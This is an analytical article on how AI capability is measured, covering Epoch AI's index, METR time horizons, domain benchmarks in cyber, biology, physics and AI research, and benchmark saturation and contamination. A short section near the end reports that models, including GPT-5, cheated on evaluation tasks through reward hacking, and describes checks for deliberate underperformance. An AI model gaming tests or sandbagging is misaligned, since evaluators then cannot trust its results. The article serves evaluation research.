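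Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the pace roughly doubled around April of that year, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived a few months later. But many new benchmarks appeared around the same time in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks that reasoning models are best at. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as he would expect if the tests had moved towards the new models' strengths.

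METR's horizons also sped up in 2024, but Lewis argues that this may not be independent confirmation, because METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply. He calls his explanation far from conclusive. A real acceleration is at least as plausible, since developers changed how they trained models in that period. Refitting the index with only the benchmarks that existed when each model came out would help separate the two explanations.

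Epoch AI partly anticipates the criticism in its FAQ, where it says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. Time horizons, for instance, grow exponentially when the ECI grows steadily, so one person can call AI progress "linear" and another "exponential" based on the same results. But Epoch AI also says that a change in the slope of the ECI trend indicates faster or slower progress, which is true only if the index's intervals are equal. The evidence for the order of the models and for a large rise since 2023 is much stronger than the evidence that progress in one year was 1.5 times as fast as in another.

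### What a single number leaves out

A single scale makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and on the whole they do. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. These figures probably overstate how closely abilities are correlated among today's models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations when a benchmark covers a long period.

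Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the common factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats the process on the variation left over. The first component captured about half the variation and gave the benchmarks positive weights, as a measure of general capability should. Epoch AI first had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

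The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 had the lowest. The remaining components were small enough to be noise. Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

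Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared predicted scores with real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its field, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security.

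A common factor can arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are unrelated but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both cases. The difference matters to forecasters because a high ECI would be good evidence about an untested skill only in the deep case. In the contingent case, they would also need to know whether anyone had trained the model for that skill.

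Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence. Neither piece of evidence rules out substantial transfer between skills. Even in the contingent case, the index could keep rising as long as developers could afford to work on every skill.

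### Training for the tests and revised scores

Developers can also optimize their models for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leads it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, open-weight models are further behind closed ones than the index suggests.

Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report every result. These steps do little to correct for training aimed at the test, since a model trained on a particular type of question will score well on it no matter who runs the test.

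Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are a possible example from the early data. Both had an ECI of about 114, but Falcon scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 84%. Qwen's developers may have trained it on similar problems, or it may be better at mathematics than at other things. An outsider can't tell which from the scores alone.

Finally, a model's ECI can change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. If only weak models have been tested on a new benchmark, Ho and colleagues think the method will probably overestimate its difficulty. Once stronger models have been tested, the estimate can fall, which reduces the credit given to a model that did well on the benchmark early on. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers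 would be the same.

Epoch AI says that values may shift slightly as a result, but some have shifted more. Baichuan2-13B fell from 102 in the early data to 92 on its current page, a difference equivalent to two doublings of the METR horizon under the 5-point rule. New scores, the new fitting method or both could be responsible. Old models are especially likely to move because they are far from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 130 and 150. If a refit brings those two closer together before they are fixed at these values, the rest of the scale stretches, and the models furthest away move the most. Measurements of progress with the ECI should therefore use values from a single version of the index.

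## How fast AI improves in separate fields

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines all fields into one number, and METR's main time-horizon record covers mostly software. In July 2025, METR checked whether time horizons were growing as fast in other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* draws on nine existing benchmarks covering areas such as science questions, mathematics competitions, programming and computer use.

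In science, mathematics and programming, the best models of the time had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, in which a model operates a desktop computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

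When two fields improve at the same rate, a gap between their levels means one is behind the other by a fixed time. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. METR therefore put computer use about two years behind the other fields.

### Getting horizons from other people's benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks weren't designed to measure horizons, and many come with only an overall percentage for each model. METR therefore had to work out how long the tasks take people and how quickly models' success falls as tasks get longer.

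METR estimated the human times from whatever information it could find. For OSWorld, it divided the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, people's success rate on the tasks, to allow for failed attempts. For a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it assumed that the 15 questions share the exam's 180 minutes and that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For MATH, a set of competition problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself.

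METR could estimate each model's horizon and the slope of its success curve together when it had separate results for easier and harder tasks. If it had only an overall percentage, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own task suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people two minutes and a model completes 80% of them. The log-odds of success are 1.39, which at a slope of 0.6 corresponds to 2.3 doublings of task length, so the model's horizon is about 10 minutes. The horizon would be 49 minutes if the true slope were 0.3, and 4.5 minutes if it were 1.2. The slope makes no difference at a score of 50%, so the method works best when a model's horizon is close to the length of the benchmark's typical task.

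METR tested this shortcut against its usual method on its own suite. The horizons from the two methods differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut made progress look faster than it was.

METR abandoned time horizons for video because a question about a long video often needs no more steps than one about a short video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes. In such cases, METR suggests reporting the percentage of correct answers instead.

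The study may also have missed fields where AI improves slowly. METR thinks researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that the study's benchmarks mostly leave out.

### Computer use since the study

AI models are now close to the maximum score on the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86% of the tasks in the benchmark's verified version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). XLANG Lab and its collaborators had already published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours. One task requires the model to file an expense claim across several applications while new emails change what it has to do. Claude Opus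 4.8 scored 83.5% on the old test but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

These figures allow a rough test of METR's finding. If every task took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6, a score of 20.6% would mean a 50% horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's study implies a horizon of about two minutes for computer use in March 2025. Doubling every four months would have raised that to about 27 minutes by June 2026, so computer use seems to have roughly followed the trend. But this evidence is weak because a slope of 0.3 would give a horizon of 4 minutes, and a slope of 1.2 would give 44. XLANG Lab found that agents often have trouble with tasks that are easy for people, which suggests a shallow slope and so a horizon nearer the low end of that range.

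Later scores are higher but hard to compare. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev's leaderboard, *OSWorld 2*, lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Partial scores give credit for unfinished work. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks outright, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading.

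### Cyber security

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained exercises in which the model must find and exploit a weakness, for example in a web application. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

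In late 2023, the best models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later, they succeeded 50% of the time. In 2025, the AI Security Institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

AISI also converts its results into time horizons using METR's method. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. The 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate the horizon grows nearly sixfold a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate.

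AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months may be shorter partly because it covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. METR's doubling times also get shorter when the trend starts later. The revised figure is for the 80% horizon, but this doesn't explain the change, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it shortens the measured horizons of newer models more, since they gain more from extra tokens. Horizons would therefore probably have grown even faster with a higher limit.

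Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were then well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI couldn't say how far above, because measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and its suite had none for these two. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

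AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, are harder. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed the other range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. These networks have no active defenders, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

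### Epoch AI's indices for single fields

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This supports AISI's finding but is only partly independent evidence, because the index includes AISI's own exercises and cyber ranges.

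The index mostly covers writing code to exploit a known weakness. The best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding weaknesses in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations recorded. In May 2026 the number was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free model use for this work, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched harder. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

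Epoch AI also has indices for mathematics and software engineering. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only benchmarks from one field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software. Each uses the same two fixed points as the general index, so every field gains exactly 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The indices can still show that one model jumped ahead in a field, or that a developer's models went from weak to strong in it.

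Mathematics is also running out of hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

### Chemistry and biology

In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts on more than 280 open-ended questions per subject. It doesn't publish time horizons for these fields. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score. Their results in chemistry were catching up quickly.

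On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. The first models that could write workable laboratory instructions appeared in late 2024. In another AISI study, non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These results cover only models released by October 2025.

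Scores relative to experts aren't directly comparable across tests. A perfect score would be 163% above the biologists' 38%, but only 56% above the 64% that experts scored on one of AISI's tests with photographs. A smaller lead for AI may therefore only mean that the experts scored higher.

### Physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Many of the specialists who contributed problems adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the answer couldn't be guessed or looked up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, though nobody timed people on the full set.

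GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools to run code, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web search, both scored 46, so they had apparently memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

Each model's score comes from a single run, so small differences between the scores mean little. All five models date from 2026, so the results also can't show how fast AI has improved at physics.

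### Designing experiments in AI research

For AI research, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a trend going back to 2023. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results. Its eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes each experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt is given 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. *TasteVal* compares the models with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from 24 experts who worked under the same conditions.

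The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

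Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much computing each attempt used. By this measure, models' results relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. Diminishing returns could explain much of the difference. If scores rise slowly late in an attempt, a model that ends slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

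The models' experiments have improved but haven't yet led to new ideas. The researchers found that every component in 540 submissions from 18 models already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions.

### Comparing the rates

The table lists doubling times from these records.

| Field | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software (AISI's estimate from METR's results) | human time for tasks at 80% success | 4.2 months since late 2024 |
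| Cyber security (AISI) | human time for tasks at 80% success | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Mock AIME mathematics (METR) | human time for tasks at 50% success | about 3 months, as of July 2025 |
| Self-driving (METR) | average time between failures | about 20 months, as of July 2025 |
| AI research (Jaffe and Sherburn) | compute efficiency relative to experts | 3.0 months since December 2025 |
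| AI research (Jaffe and Sherburn) | final score relative to experts | 14.6 months since 2023 |

Software and cyber security are the fairest fields to compare because their figures use the same unit and success rate and cover the same period. Even so, AISI sets a tight limit on tokens, while METR aims to give models enough to reach their best performance. The mathematics figures use nearly the same unit, but METR estimated the human times from the length of an exam. The AI research figures can't be ranked against any of these because they measure compute efficiency rather than task length. They also depend heavily on the measure used, as the same experiments gave doubling times of 3.0 and 14.6 months.

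Rates of progress in two fields may not be comparable even when they are measured in the same unit. Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons were easiest to extend between 2 and 30 minutes. In 2025 and 2026, computer use may have been in that range while software was beyond it.

Percentages from different tests are even harder to compare, including those within one field. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on TheoPhysEval came out in October 2026. The same month, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on problems that changed the assumptions of published physics research, and the models solved between 19% and 74% of them without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt, another set of research problems, was 32%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked the CritPt questions and worked out their own answers, and the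 model scored 87.5% on the 54 questions they kept. Most of the increase came from differences in how the two groups ran and graded the test. Someone who compared the 32% with a software score would have wrongly concluded that models were poor at physics.

Progress is best recorded in fields where a program can check the answers, because testers can then run many models many times at low cost. Developers can also use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of their tasks. The models' compute multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The fall was similar for both models, so the test gave no evidence that progress is slower when the scoring method is hidden.

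### Whether progress in one field predicts another

The correlations Epoch AI found between fields don't show when one field will catch up with another. The close match between software and cyber security is the best evidence that progress in one field can predict progress in another, but these two fields share many skills, and METR's suite includes some cyber tasks. Computer use appears to have followed behind software, if the rough conversion of its scores into time horizons is right.

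Even within a single field, AI improves at some tasks later than others. In mid-2024, AISI first saw a model beat experts at fixing laboratory problems described in text. It did not see this on questions that included photographs until mid-2025.

The general ECI failed more clearly as a guide to experiment design, the skill TasteVal measures. Before December 2025, TasteVal's compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7-point rise in the general ECI. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). A forecaster using the old relationship would have expected a 14-point rise in the ECI to nearly double models' efficiency at designing experiments. At the new rate, their efficiency would increase roughly eightfold.

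AI progress has also differed between mathematics and physics. By October 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In theoretical physics, they could do nearly every calculation in TheoPhysEval, yet Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough by an agent working alone. They point out that physicists must build a theory and find a good question before they have anything to calculate. In their experience, which they haven't tried to measure, agents choose uninteresting questions and are poor at switching to an easier related problem when they get stuck.

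## When a benchmark fills up or changes

Few long records of AI progress come from a single unchanged test. Testers replace tasks once models get nearly all of them right, and they update the software that runs the models. Sometimes they discover that questions were faulty or that the answers were in models' training data. Any of this can change the slope of a trend line even if the models improved at a steady pace.

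### Running out of tasks that models fail

METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. The suite was nearly saturated because the best models failed too few of its tasks.

METR can pin down a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails some tasks. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of one length and the success curve has a slope of 0.6. If a model passes 10 of them, one more failure lowers its estimated horizon by about a fifth. If it passes 19, one more failure lowers the estimate by more than half. If it passes all 20, the results put a lower limit on the horizon but no upper limit.

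Claude Opus 4.6 was already near this point in February 2026. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that should take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five it never solved. METR's interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks METR had tested.

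Estimates can also be fragile well below the ceiling if few tasks have the right length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose first estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The model passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon. But it passed none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The critique objects that an estimate can depend on as few as 14 samples.

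Near the ceiling, errors in the task lengths also start to bias the results. Some tasks labelled as long are really short, and some labelled as short are really long, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so a curve that falls too slowly puts its 50% horizon too high and its 80% horizon too low. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting this could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction in the 50% horizons of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

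Adding longer tasks to a benchmark that has filled up makes its estimates more precise. When METR roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The main difficulty is the human time required. METR's usual four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert work, which helps explain why it estimated human completion times for most of its long tasks instead of measuring them.

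Suitable long tasks may also be scarce. Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually splits into parts that several people can work on at once, so METR wouldn't count it as a single task. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That could extend the scale, but METR would have to work out how the new unit relates to the old one.

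AI models can't yet replace people in writing benchmarks. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's index links easier benchmarks to harder ones, so it can keep measuring progress after models reach the top of any one benchmark, but people still have to write the harder ones.

### Linking an old suite to its replacement

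When testers replace a benchmark, they need to know how scores on the old version relate to scores on the new one. They can find out by running some of the same models on both. These shared models are called anchors, and the simplest way to use them is to fit a straight line:

g(new) = α + β·g(old)

Here g is the scale on which the tester compares scores, such as the base-2 logarithm for time horizons. (α and β mean something different in METR's success curve.) If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. If β is greater than 1, the new suite widens the gaps between horizons on this scale, so the same progress looks faster.

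In an August 2026 audit of public evidence on AI progress, Costa fitted this line to seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its suite. The estimate of β was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A tenfold rise on the old scale therefore corresponds to about a sixteenfold rise on the new one (10^1.206 ≈ 16), with the interval running from about 10.5-fold to 25-fold.

The figures that METR published in January 2026 show where the stretch comes from.

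| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

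Fitting the line to these seven models gives a β of about 1.26. Costa's slightly lower figure may come from a calculation mistake that METR corrected in March. Without the two versions of GPT-4, β drops to about 1.03, which is almost no stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 5.2-fold on the old suite and 5.3-fold on the new one.

The conversion from tenfold to sixteenfold therefore applies mainly to comparisons that go back to GPT-4. GPT-4's horizons are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for models, so a small change in the tasks can change those horizons a lot. Results from five newer models with fairly similar horizons don't give a precise estimate of β, but they provide little evidence that the new suite exaggerates growth during 2025.

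Some readers took the new suite as evidence about the pace of AI progress. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* contrasted growth of about tenfold a year with about threefold before 2024. The change of suite can't explain most of that difference, because the old suite already showed growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. The new suite had a larger effect on the trend since 2023, shortening its doubling time by 21%, more than twice the largest change ErnestScribbler got by allowing for errors in the human times.

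The choice of g can also decide whether a new test appears to stretch the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. β was 0.976 with scores converted to log-odds, so the scale hardly changed, but it was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. Log-odds suit scores limited to between 0% and 100%, but so do other scales. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are also different tests, whichever scale is used.

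Seven anchors can reliably detect only a large distortion. Costa calculates that METR's seven give an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 anchors spread out in the same way. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce that number.

Each extra anchor takes METR at least one to two weeks to test, and METR already lacks the capacity to test every major release. It also couldn't re-test some models from its first suite because companies had withdrawn them. Re-testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold. Open-weight models make better long-term anchors because anyone can keep a copy, and METR measured several in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

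Few systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and the evidence relies heavily on METR. Costa also found that only six of the 71 quantitative results came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa worked alone on a selected sample and took horizons only from METR's second suite. That choice excluded the open-weight models that METR had measured with the first suite.

### Running the same model in two ways

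A score can jump even when the model and the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one scaffold and 70.3% in another, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize, which runs the test, designed its standard scaffold to be the same for every company's models. With it, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other scaffold uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

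In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official scaffold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the older parts of long conversations. Losing this information matters a great deal in a test that rewards learning from earlier moves. OpenAI had trained the model to work with its reasoning retained, and customers use it that way. ARC Prize replied that settings specific to one company would make the comparison unfair.

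The standard score shows what a model can do with the same minimal support as its competitors, and the score in the developer's scaffold is closer to what a customer would get. Both are useful, but combining them in one trend is misleading. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the developer's. The standard score rose by 7.6 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but someone who compared the first model's standard score with the second's 100% in the developer's scaffold would see a rise of 37 points. GPT-6 Astra had already saturated the test in the developer's scaffold, so scores there could show almost no further progress.

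Routine software updates can have similar effects. When METR moved its evaluations to new software in January 2026, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Chance explains some of this, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old system. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026.

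Testers can avoid such breaks by fixing the scaffold and the inference budget, but a fixed setup may understate what newer models can do. AISI's token limit on cyber tasks limits newer models more than older ones. Testers could instead run every model with and without the fixed setup, but the two runs of GPT-6 Astra cost ARC Prize about $45,000 in total.

### Faulty and leaked questions

The original SWE-bench contained some tasks that no model could complete, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked. Companies then used it widely to show how good their models were at programming. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in models'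 training data.

Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown, OpenAI reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the audit covered 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific function names that the instructions didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrelated features.

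These figures imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The faulty tasks could therefore have caused much of the slowdown. A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores could easily have mistaken this ceiling for a limit on the models' abilities.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could reproduce exact fixes from the benchmark. A model that has memorised a fix can even pass a faulty task, because the fix includes the function name that the instructions left out, so such a pass is better evidence of memorisation than of programming skill.

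It is hard to say how far contamination raised the scores. Models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, but SWE-bench Pro draws on a wider range of software and may simply be harder. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so its choice of replacement isn't neutral. Epoch AI gives the criticism some support by labeling SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

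The best protection against leaks is to keep the questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisation reports the best scores only on private and "semi-private" tasks, to reduce the risk that developers have trained on them. Even a private test can leak when a tester sends its questions to a company's servers. When METR tests open-weight models on outside servers, it uses only providers that agree not to keep the data. Secrecy also has a scientific drawback, because outsiders can't check the questions for faults.

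Human testing can catch many faulty questions before models are tested on them. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. This works because the puzzles need no special training. It would be far harder for research-level questions, where few people can check an answer and even specialists make mistakes, as TheoPhysEval showed.

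Correcting a benchmark creates a new version. If testers remove 82 faulty tasks, they have to recalculate the old scores without them, which requires each model's result on every task, not just the overall percentage its developer published. Contamination is harder to correct because a model that has seen some answers may have learned something that helps it on other tasks.

### Cheating by models

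Reward hacking can let a model pass even a sound task. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and the system detected many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). If testers count such runs as successes, the model looks more capable than it is.

The review also looked for the opposite problem, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model, and the answers made METR more confident in its results. An outside tester can repeat this kind of check only if the developer cooperates and shares the model's reasoning.

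METR's human review of suspicious runs is slow and relies partly on judgment. When a model is near the top of the suite, a few of these decisions can change its estimated horizon substantially, because each failure has such a large effect on the estimate.

METR also repairs or removes tasks that are easy to exploit. Besides dropping 15 tasks in January 2026, it changed another 53, generally because of loopholes, confusing instructions or scoring errors. These 68 tasks made up 40% of the first suite. The repairs make the new results more trustworthy but, along with other changes, harder to compare with the old ones.

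## From test scores to real work

A benchmark with sound tasks and honest scoring can still mislead if its score doesn't measure the ability its name suggests. Designers of psychological tests call this the question of construct validity, the extent to which a test's scores reflect the ability of interest (the construct) and little else. SWE-bench Verified records whether a model's patch (a set of changes to a program) passes some prewritten tests. The more a software engineer's job involves other work, the less well this measures skill at software engineering.

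A benchmark can also be valid for one use but not another. It may rank models correctly while greatly overstating how much of a job they can do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether the tasks in METR's suite that take people longer are also harder for models. The plots can't show whether the suite resembles real work.

### What the tasks leave out

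Most AI benchmarks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Their instructions need to be complete because the model usually can't ask questions. At work, finding out what someone wants is often a large part of the task, which makes real requests awkward to use as tests. OpenAI notes that people wrote the problem reports in open-source projects for each other, often as part of a long discussion, so the report, the final code and the tests don't always match.

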